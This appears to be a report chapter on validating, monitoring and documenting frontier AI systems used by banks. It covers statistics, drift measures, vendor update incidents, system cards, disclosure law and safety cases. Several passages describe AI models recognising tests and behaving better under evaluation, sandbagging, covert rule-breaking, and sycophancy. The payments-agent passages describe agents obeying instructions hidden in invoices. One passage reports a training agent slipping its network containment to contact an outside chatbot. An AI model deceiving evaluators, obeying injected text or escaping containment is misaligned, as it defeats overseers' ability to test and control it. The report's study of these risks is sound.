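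The bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But a rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 failures in ten million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in ten million, the bank would need about 30 million tests without a failure. If a person spent two minutes checking each result, the work would take a million hours.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 tests are 100 variations on each of 30 situations, and the system nearly always handles all the variations of a situation alike, the bank has the equivalent of about 30 independent tests, and the bound is close to 10%.

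It is harder to establish that test cases resemble real use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, and that with frontier systems people have to look beyond the intended uses. Attackers add to the problem because they choose their inputs. A hidden instruction that fools an agent might never appear in a million ordinary invoices, but a thief who discovers it can send it every day.

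Engineers in other industries estimate the chance of a rare failure by breaking it into steps. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which assigned probabilities to smaller failures and combined them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A bank could try the same with its payments agent. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, the agent follows 2% of these instructions, and the payment software fails to block 1% of the resulting payments. The chance that an invoice leads to a theft is then 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.01, or two in ten million.

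The 2% is the weak point in this estimate. If thieves learn which instruction works and send only that one, the agent may follow it nearly every time, and the expected number of thefts rises from two to about 100. Jackson and colleagues explain that the engineering method assumes people can identify in advance how a system might fail, so it is a poor fit for language models in open-ended settings unless it is significantly adapted. The method is still a good way to find out which safeguard the estimate depends on. Here, the bank can test and repair its payment software much more thoroughly than the agent.

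### Systems that can recognize a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same in tests as in use, but it may not if it can detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Ordinary clues may reveal a test, such as a made-up company name, an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave, or a question in the style of a known benchmark.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, meaning that if given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The human comparison group reached 0.92.

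There is evidence that some models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests.

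Developers have reported the same problem in system cards, their published reports on testing new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed some of the internal quantities associated with recognizing tests, misbehavior became somewhat more common. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this awareness in early testing that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR (2026), another outside evaluator, found in August that AI agents under evaluation took a strong interest in how the evaluation scored them.

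Counting explicit remarks probably understates how often models recognize tests, since a model can recognize one without writing that it has. Running more tests doesn't correct the error this recognition causes. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1% of real uses, recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 3,000 tests the bank would see about three failures instead of 30. With 300,000 tests it would still measure a failure rate of about 0.1%, more precisely than before but well below the real rate of 1%.

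Evaluation awareness matters most when a test measures how a system chooses to behave. It matters less when a test measures whether the system can read a blurred invoice, because knowing that it is being tested doesn't help the system read it. A system could still do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a bank that checks results on real invoices in ordinary operation gives the system fewer clues that it is being tested.

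### What can replace back-testing

The closest substitute is to compare outputs with outcomes in narrow uses where the outcome is recorded anyway. If a frontier system estimates probabilities of default, the bank can tabulate the estimates as it would a scorecard's and compare them with actual defaults after a year. If the system routes complaints to departments, the bank can count how often a department sends one back. SR 26-2 suggests a similar approach for models that rely on expert judgment, using quantitative outcomes analysis to help evaluate that judgment.

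The best time to start the comparison is before the system affects anyone. Dutta and colleagues ran the sepsis model for more than five months while hiding its scores from clinicians, so the scores couldn't influence treatment or the recorded outcomes. A bank could likewise have a frontier system assess every new applicant while the existing scorecard makes the decisions. SR 11-7 recommended such parallel tests when a bank adjusts a model. The applications are real, so the system has fewer signs that it is being tested, and the outcomes haven't happened yet, so they can't be in its training data. However, the bank has to wait for those outcomes, and the developer may have replaced the model before the year is over.

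A randomized trial can directly test whether a system helps or harms the people using it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use mid-2025 AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks, which is not a significant difference. Knowledge tests couldn't have shown this, because a model can give correct advice that a beginner can't carry out.

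But so few people finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The models it tested were also already out of date when the results appeared. A bank can run cheaper trials on its own work, for instance by giving a chatbot to a random half of its complaint handlers and comparing how many of each group's customers have to complain again.

For memos and summaries, the bank can have people check a random sample against the original documents. If reviewers find serious errors in 12 of 400 memos, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% range of about 1.7% to 5.2%. A sample of this size is large enough to decide whether loan officers can rely on the memos, but far too small to find an error that occurs once in 100,000. The reviewers need the borrower's file as well as the memo, because without the file they can only judge how well the memo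 reads.

Incident reports can reveal those rarer failures. If a failure happens once in 100,000 uses, ten million uses will produce about 100 cases, many more than any practical test would find. But the reports arrive after the harm and cover only what someone noticed and reported. To calculate an incident rate, a bank also has to know how many times people used the system. Ten reports are alarming if they come from 1,000 uses but may be reassuring if they come from ten million, provided that people would have noticed any other failures.

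SR 11-7 covered cases in which a bank lacks the data to validate a model before using it. It called for the bank to document the gap, tell senior managers and make up for the uncertainty with other controls. A bank using a payments agent could start with a low daily limit, enforced by the payment software, and raise it only as the agent's record of correctly paid invoices grows.

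## Monitoring a model after it is approved

Ongoing monitoring shows whether a model still performs as it did in validation once it is making real decisions and conditions have changed. Validation before use covers the cases that the validator had at the time. For example, a bank that raises a payments agent's limit as its record improves is assuming that the same agent will handle next month's invoices, and monitoring tests that assumption.

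SR 11-7 called for banks to start monitoring a model as soon as they put it into production. Banks were to check that incoming data were still accurate and complete, repeat many of the tests from development, and review each model at least once a year. SR 26-2, from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, drops the yearly interval and bases the frequency on the type of model, its materiality and how often new data arrive.

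### The population stability index

A lender has to wait a year to learn whether this month's borrowers default, but it can see today whether this month's applicants differ from those in its development data. The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The lender divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share of recent applicants (the actual share) with its share of the development data (the expected share):

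PSI = sum over bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose half of the applicants in the development data scored below 220 and half scored 220 or more. If 60% of this month's applicants fall in the lower band, the index is

(0.60 − 0.50) × ln(0.60/0.50) + (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another.

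By convention, lenders treat a value below 0.1 as stable, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and anything higher as a major shift. These thresholds have little theory behind them. They stay the same for any number of bands and applicants, although chance alone produces larger values in small samples. If two groups of applicants come from the same population, the index averages roughly

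(number of bands − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

where n and m are the sizes of the groups. With ten bands and 100 applicants in each group, this comes to 0.18, so a small lender would often investigate a shift that never happened. With 100,000 in each group it comes to 0.00018. A value of 0.04 would then be overwhelming evidence of a real change, though the convention calls it stable.

The index also does not measure the direction of a shift or its effect on outcomes. A move from 50/50 to 40/60 gives 0.04 as well, even though the applicants have become safer. If a recession doubles everyone's odds of default before anything on their applications changes, the index stays near zero while losses climb. Lenders can therefore use it as an early warning, but they still need outcomes analysis.

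### Changes that the bank does not make

A lender can read the index as a measure of its applicants because it knows the scorecard hasn't changed. Only approved people can change the formula, and the lender logs each change. Anyone who doubts the log can rescore an old application. If the applicant in the worked example no longer gets log-odds of −0.6, the scorecard has changed.

The supplier of a frontier model usually runs it on its own computers and can replace it overnight, so a bank that uses the model may not hear about the change. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund that trades on signals from another firm's language model. If that firm upgrades the model, the fund's returns may shift without setting off any of its alerts, because each component still works when checked separately.

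The bank's own staff can also change a system without touching the model. For example, the credit department might revise a lending policy that the memo chatbot looks up, or the technology department might give an agent a new search tool. Neither department would think of this as changing a model, so neither would tell the validators. Rerunning an old case is also less informative, because the system may give a different recommendation even when nothing has changed.

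In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tried to measure silent changes by comparing the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of its programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this partly measured format. The June version put markers around its code so that it would display neatly, and the test tried to run the markers too. Although these models are obsolete, the difference between a change of format and a loss of ability still matters to a bank. A change of format can break the software that reads a system's output, but it is much easier to fix than a decline in the system's programming ability.

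### The April 2025 sycophancy update

A supplier can test an update in several ways, approve it, and still have to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, in that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

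The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that such ratings can favor agreeable answers, and that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' vague objection and launched the new version.

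By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. It relied on measures such as ratings and side-by-side preferences, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to score well. A bank could make the same mistake by monitoring a customer-service chatbot through satisfaction scores, which might rise if the chatbot began promising refunds that customers weren't owed.

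OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it included too little about the changes in its release notes. An inventory entry that read "GPT-4o" would have been correct before the update, while it was live, and after OpenAI withdrew it. A bank that sampled the system's answers on the first of each month would have missed the whole episode. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good.

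### Faults around an unchanged model

A model's answers can also get worse while its weights stay the same. In August and September 2025, three bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), one was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another was a misconfiguration that corrupted the text from some servers, and the third came from a compiler, the software that turns programs into machine instructions. Each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports didn't point to a single cause.

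According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one of the Sonnet 4 bugs lasted from 5 August to 4 September and affected a small percentage of requests, which rose from 29 August. A fault that affects few requests is very hard to detect by testing. Suppose a bank reruns 200 test questions every day, the system normally gets 90% right, and a fault halves its success rate on the requests affected. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the overall rate falls to about 83%, a drop of more than three standard deviations that the bank would probably notice. If it affects 1%, the rate falls by less than half a point, and the bank would need about 18,000 questions for the drop to reach two standard deviations.

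Anthropic's own evaluations missed the bugs. In *Anthropic*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Detailed reports from users helped Anthropic find the bugs.

Customers can't detect every drop in a model's performance by watching for a new version number. Anthropic has said that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number, but Willison (2025) describes a faulty update to Anthropic's serving software that degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours with no change in version number.

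In 2026 the trouble was in the product built around the model. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for six weeks about its quality, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| In force, 2026 | Change | Purpose | Effect |
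|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March – 7 April | Lower default for how long the model reasons | Shorter delays | Users found it less intelligent |
| 26 March – 10 April | Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | Cheaper, faster restarts | A bug cleared it at every turn, so the agent lost track of why it had made earlier choices |
| 16 – 20 April | An instruction to keep messages short | Less wordy output | Worse programming |

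Anthropic had tested the third change for several weeks and found no decline. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop. The bug in the second change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company.

Users noticed the decline much sooner. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that users were largely to blame. Anthropic later said that users' reports had allowed it to find and fix the faults.

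None of the three changes affected customers whose own software called the model directly. A bank could therefore have run two systems on the same model version, one degraded and the other working normally.

### What a bank can watch

Because so many parts can change, a bank has to monitor what the system does as well as what goes into it. It can start by rerunning a fixed, private set of test cases on a schedule and after every change it knows about. Comparing results case by case is better than comparing totals, because ten new successes can offset ten new failures in a total. The set also has to cover a wide range of work, or it will miss a decline, as Anthropic's narrower tests did.

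Fixed tests cover only the problems that someone thought of in advance. To find others, reviewers can read a random sample of real transcripts. This is easier for the bank than for the supplier, because the bank can usually look at its own employees' sessions, subject to its privacy rules, while Anthropic's engineers often couldn't look at their customers' sessions.

Banks can also monitor a model using the override records they already collect. SR 11-7 advises that a model often needs revision if staff override it frequently, or if their overrides consistently improve on its results. For the memo chatbot, the bank can record how often loan officers rewrite its conclusions. If that rate falls, the memos may have improved, or the officers may have stopped reading them carefully.

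Complaints can reveal faults that no test covers, as they did for Claude. But like other incident reports, they arrive late, and Anthropic found the early ones hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

The bank can track the number and size of an agent's payments, how often it asks a person for help, and how often the payment software blocks it. The population stability index works on these figures, but its usual thresholds can mislead. Suppose an agent used to pay 90% of invoices, refer 8% to an employee and reject 2%, and now pays 94%, refers 5% and rejects 1%. The index is only 0.02, which a lender would call stable. Yet referrals have fallen by more than a third and rejections by half, which is what the bank would see if the agent had become careless.

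Under the OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners, as summarized by Morrison Foerster, monitoring may address both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, with thresholds that reflect how much a system normally varies and how quickly it changes.

### Measuring the spread of answers

A bank can't tell a real change from ordinary variation until it knows how much a system's answers vary when nothing has changed. Garcia-Lorite and Merino tried their method of repeating a request many times on a small lending task. They described a borrower with an income of €60,000, debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments, and supplied the rules for classifying the borrower. Under those rules, debt payments between 30% and 50% of income mean medium risk. The borrower's ratio is 40%, so the correct answer is medium.

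They put the question to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in five wordings, with 100 runs at each of three temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words. The answers depended strongly on the wording, and the error they observed was a high-risk classification. Asking the model to review the ratio wasn't enough to fix this, and some alternative wordings made its answers worse.

One wording also asked for an explanation. In some responses, the model began with "High risk", worked through the figures and then corrected its answer. The final answer was right in every response to that wording, but a program that read only the first line would have recorded errors. A bank's monitoring figures can therefore change because someone has altered the program that reads the answers.

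In their other experiment, Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked the same model for the best music album ever. At the lowest temperature, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of 50 runs and *Abbey Road* in the rest. When they told it "I am American" before asking, *Abbey Road* became the most common answer. The total variation distance between the two sets of answers was 0.54, meaning that more than half of the answers had shifted.

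The placement of information also mattered. At the highest temperature, the model still occasionally chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* after the user's dislike of it was stated in a separate message. When that statement was in the same message as the question, or in an attached file, the model never chose the album in 300 runs. A bank should therefore test the effect of moving an instruction, even if the wording stays the same.

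Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest storing the distribution of a model's answers and comparing later distributions with either the original or the previous period's. Comparing with the original is safer. If 3% of answers shift in the same direction every month, no monthly comparison looks alarming, but 36% have shifted after a year. Total variation distance is also better here than the population stability index, which divides by each answer's share of the original sample. That share is zero for any answer that didn't appear in the sample.

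The number of runs determines which changes a bank can detect. The researchers described a difference of more than six percentage points as a change. With 50 runs and a 90/10 split, chance alone would produce a difference that large in about a quarter of comparisons, far too often for a bank to use that threshold as an alarm. To detect a rise in a wrong answer from 10% to 15%, a bank would need about 300 runs each time. Rare answers take more runs to find. For one version of the album question, the model gave 7 different answers in 50 runs and 11 in 300.

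### Pinned versions and change notices

A pinned version is a model that the supplier agrees to keep available, unchanged, under a specific name. In a change notice, the supplier tells customers in advance what it will change and when. Together, these would restore much of the oversight the bank has with a scorecard. Each change of model would again have a date and a person responsible for it, and the bank could run the old and new versions on the same cases before switching.

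Pinning a model version would have protected a bank from the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, if OpenAI had still offered the earlier one. It would not have helped with the 2025 bugs in Claude, because they came from the servers and the model version had not changed. Pinning also would not have kept Claude Code from getting worse in 2026. To avoid that, the bank would have needed to build its own product on the model and control the instructions and settings.

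A supplier's notice of a change helps only if someone at the bank then measures the effect. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, it told users in the product, and most of them kept the new setting. A supplier also can't give notice of a bug it hasn't found.

The bank can keep its own record, whatever the supplier offers. With each output, it can store the model version, settings, instructions, tools, and the versions of any documents the system looked up. Without these details, nobody can tell whether two results came from the same system. Published bias audits often omit even the model version.

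Even a pinned system needs monitoring, because customers will ask new kinds of questions and thieves will try new tricks. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the bank may have to validate a replacement on the supplier's schedule. When a fault appears, the supplier may need a day to reverse it, as OpenAI did, or several weeks to find it. A bank that relies on the system for urgent work needs a way to suspend it and return the work to people until the fault is fixed.

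## Documenting a model

Anyone who has to repair or replace a faulty model needs a written account of how it works, because the people who built it may have left or may misremember it. Regulators set a standard for this in SR 11-7. The OCC's published text requires documentation detailed enough for "parties unfamiliar with a model" to understand how the model operates, its limitations and its assumptions.

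The standard for documentation is whether a reader can use it, not how long it is. A bank can test a file by giving it to an analyst who has never seen the model and asking them to work out a particular applicant's score. The file is incomplete if the analyst has to ask the developer for help.

### What a scorecard's file contains

A good file for the worked scorecard would contain:

- its purpose, which is to decide on credit card applications, and the uses that the lender has ruled out
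- the past applicants whose records the developers used, with dates, numbers and exclusions
- exact definitions of default and of each of the three facts
- the formula, the conversion to points and the cut-off
- the reasons for including each fact and for leaving others out
- test results and known limits, such as a lack of data from recessions
- the names of the owner and the validator, and the dates on which they approved each version

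The analyst could use this file to score any applicant by hand, and could also use the archived records to refit the regression and check that the weights come out the same.

The definitions matter as much as the formula, because without them two analysts could apply the formula correctly and reach opposite decisions. Suppose the file doesn't state how far back a missed payment counts, and the applicant in the worked example missed one 18 months ago. If the lender looks back two years, the applicant scores 206 and fails to reach the cut-off of 210, but if it looks back only one year, the applicant scores 218 and passes.

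The formula itself can survive the loss of the file. An analyst who knows that the scorecard adds and deducts points for three facts can recover it from just four scores:

| Missed payment | Share of limit used | Years of history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 230 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 218 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 210 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 240 |

The first score is the starting total, and subtracting it from each of the other scores gives the points for one fact. But no number of scores would show why the lender counted years of history, or that all its records came from a boom. The developers have to write that down while they still know it.

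In SR 11-7, bank regulators observed that people who know a model well may not appreciate the value of documenting it, and they advised banks to give developers incentives to do so. They also wanted validators, monitoring staff and the managers who chose the model to document their own work.

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other regulators cut the passage on documentation to two sentences. They say documentation helps keep operations running, track recommendations and exceptions, and fix models. They no longer mention readers unfamiliar with a model, so the passage doesn't specify how much detail is enough. Elsewhere, they still treat documenting a model's design and assumptions as part of reviewing its conceptual soundness. Even so, a bank whose file would have failed the 2011 standard could reasonably claim to follow the new text.

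### Reproduction, challenge and responsibility

The documentation for a scorecard lets people reproduce the model and challenge it, and establishes who is responsible for it. Banks have had little reason to separate these three purposes because one set of documents serves them all. But a document about a frontier system can serve one purpose well and the others hardly at all.

No customer can rebuild a frontier model from its documentation, because the developer seldom discloses the training data and repeating the training would cost far more than a bank could justify. But a bank can reproduce its own setup from the records it keeps for monitoring, then repeat a request from last month and expect a similar answer.

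This works only while the supplier keeps that version running. After that, the bank has an accurate description of a system it can no longer use. SR 11-7 called for contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable, and a bank using a frontier system needs such a plan too. If the developer has released the model's weights, the bank can avoid the problem by keeping a copy, but it can't determine from the weights what data the model was trained on.

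Using the documentation to challenge a frontier model is even harder. A critic of a scorecard can dispute an assumption in its file, because a person chose each fact the scorecard uses for a reason, but nobody chose most of what a frontier model does. Some developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, but training only approximates those aims. Developers discover much of what a model can do by testing it afterwards, so their model documentation is mainly a record of what they found. A list of known failures is useful, but it depends on what the testers thought to try, so a critic can't treat it as a complete list of the model's limits.

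A bank can give critics more to examine by documenting a single use of a model. The file for the credit-memo chatbot might record that reviewers found serious errors in 12 of 400 memos, that all 400 concerned business loans, and that nobody has tested the chatbot on an applicant's papers written in Spanish. A critic can check or dispute each of these statements without knowing anything about the network.

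Responsibility is the easiest of the three to document. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner who was ultimately accountable for its use and performance. A bank can name an owner for a chatbot just as easily, and record who approved the instructions, who accepted the test results and who can switch it off. But the chatbot's owner has less power to fix faults, because they can't have a bad weight corrected as a scorecard's owner can. They can change the instructions, restrict the use or ask the supplier for help. The file and the supplier's contract should therefore be consistent about who has to fix which faults.

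How much suppliers should disclose is disputed. SR 11-7 called for banks to obtain evidence of how a vendor developed its model, along with test results, limitations and information about the data. If the vendor kept its code secret, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Google, which sells AI models to businesses, argues that suppliers don't need to disclose code, and that documentation is enough if a bank can use and validate the model and understand its "design, theory, and logic".

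Google is largely right about code, because the program that runs a neural network looks much the same whether the network writes good or bad credit memos. But Google's own test still requires more information than most suppliers provide. For example, a bank can't interpret a benchmark score without knowing whether the model was trained on the questions.

### From datasheets to system cards

Researchers began designing standard forms for machine-learning models because developers were sharing data and models with very little documentation. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modeled on the sheets that describe the characteristics of electronic components. A datasheet records why the data was collected, what it contains, how it was gathered and cleaned, what it should not be used for, and who maintains it.

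In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that describes a trained model's intended use, data, performance and any ethical concerns. It reports performance separately for each group. One of their examples is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. A buyer could use it to see whether errors were more common for older people or for men, which an overall average would not show.

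Such a card would suit a scorecard almost unchanged. For a general-purpose model, the entry for intended use has to cover everything from poetry to payroll, and no table of error rates can cover as much. Developers of frontier systems now publish system cards, which also deal with safeguards and with how the model behaves when it has tools. These can run to more than a hundred pages. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, has nine parts:

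| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Introduction | A general description of the training data, and how Anthropic decided to release the model |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Responses to harmful and harmless requests, child safety, political and social bias |
| Honesty | Whether the model makes false statements |
| Agentic safety | Misuse of agents, and resistance to prompt injection |
| Cyber capabilities | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
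| Reward hacking | Cheating on tasks, such as writing code that only passes the tests |
| Alignment assessment | Deception, sabotage and awareness of being tested |
| Model welfare | Possible signs of preferences or distress |
| Evaluations under Anthropic's scaling policy | Dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons |

The owner of a payments agent would start with the card's results on prompt injection, but the owner of a credit-memo chatbot would find much less of use, since Anthropic had no reason to test credit memos. Neither could judge the training data, because Anthropic names only broad sources, such as public web pages and conversations from users who had agreed to share them. The card describes the model at release, so a bank can't use it to learn about a later fault in the supplier's servers.

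Developers choose their own headings and tests, which makes model cards hard to compare. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the cards into trading cards so that people can compare models and find gaps in the reporting. Ziosi and colleagues report that adoption of model and system cards is uneven, and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse a system. That omission matters more for an agent than for a simple scoring model, because someone misusing an agent can do more with it.

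### How much developers disclose

Most AI models come from developers who face no pressure from regulators. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. They most often neglected the section on environmental impact and the two that a validator would want to read first, limitations and evaluation.

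The most thorough measurement of disclosure by large developers is an annual index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for disclosing a particular kind of information. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six.

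| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |
| All 13 | 41 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had been 58 a year earlier. It fell partly because the researchers made the test harder, replacing many indicators and raising the standard for others. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

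For a bank, specific gaps in disclosure matter more than total scores. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including Google and OpenAI, no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

The score measures only disclosure, so a high one is not evidence that a model is safe or accurate. Every indicator has the same weight, so a developer gets as much credit for disclosing how much water training used as for disclosing how much the training data overlaps with test questions. IBM's result suggests that much of the secrecy at other companies is a choice.

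The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources behind their models, perhaps because business customers ask for this information. A bank that insists on good documentation can therefore find a supplier, but it may have to accept a less capable model, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which have the strongest models, are all in the middle group.

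The models in the index date from 2025, and several legal duties to disclose have taken effect since the companies built them.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants, or price life and health insurance. Providers must prepare a technical file before putting such a system on the market, and keep the file up to date. The file covers the system's purpose, general logic, main design choices and assumptions, the origin and characteristics of its training data, human oversight, accuracy, risk management and later changes. The people responsible for the tests must date and sign the test reports.

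This is close to the standard of SR 11-7, but it has the force of law. EU lawmakers have postponed the start of the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

A lender that built its own boosted-tree model could complete most of the file from its records. But a bank that uses a general-purpose chat system to assess applicants gives the system a high-risk purpose, which makes the bank its provider under the Act. The bank then has to write the file, including a description of training data it has never seen.

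The Act eases this problem by placing separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the firms that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 includes a standard form for this documentation.

For the most powerful models, developers who follow the code also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models, which doesn't help a bank learn about the training data.

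California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish its intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments. OpenAI responded in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models it has released and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, some that it uses only internally.

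SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot's faulty memos led a bank to refuse 500 sound loans, the harm would fall far short of that. The bank would have to document this risk itself.

### Safety cases

A system card reports test results, but readers have to decide whether the results are good enough. In a safety case, the author has to make a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular use. British law has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

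A bank could write one for its payments agent. The main claim might be that fraudulent invoices cannot cost the bank more than $50,000 in a day, and it would depend on three others:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The payment software blocks anything over the daily limit | A code review, and 10,000 failed attempts to exceed the limit |
| The agent has no other way to move money | Its list of permissions, and a search by security staff for another route |
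| Nobody can raise the limit alone | Access records, and a test with one manager's password |

None of these claims requires the agent to behave well. If the bank instead claimed that the agent never obeys instructions hidden in invoices, and cited tests it had passed as evidence, a critic could identify the exact weakness in the argument, which is that testers can't foresee every invoice a thief might write.

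AI developers have written such arguments about their own models. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its models could not successfully scheme (pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes) because the models did badly on tests of acting undetected and understanding their own situation. This kind of argument holds only until a more capable model does well on the tests.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and feedback). It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

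On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards for each stage of a model's life in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company reviews a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

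A safety case for these decisions would have to change between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing and monitoring the model, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. After release, when many more people can use the model, it relies more on alignment, filters that block dangerous requests, and investigations of misuse.

An incident on 20 September tested the safeguards for the research stage. Containment failed when an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It has since added barriers in two independent layers and built a control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If a safety case treats containment,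 detection and shutdown as separate claims, a reviewer will know to ask for evidence of each, including how long a shutdown takes.

Critics object that the developer writes the case and usually wants to release the model, so it can argue persuasively for a poorly supported conclusion, perhaps without meaning to. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

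This has happened with aircraft. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that people had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, which undermined the work on its safety case.

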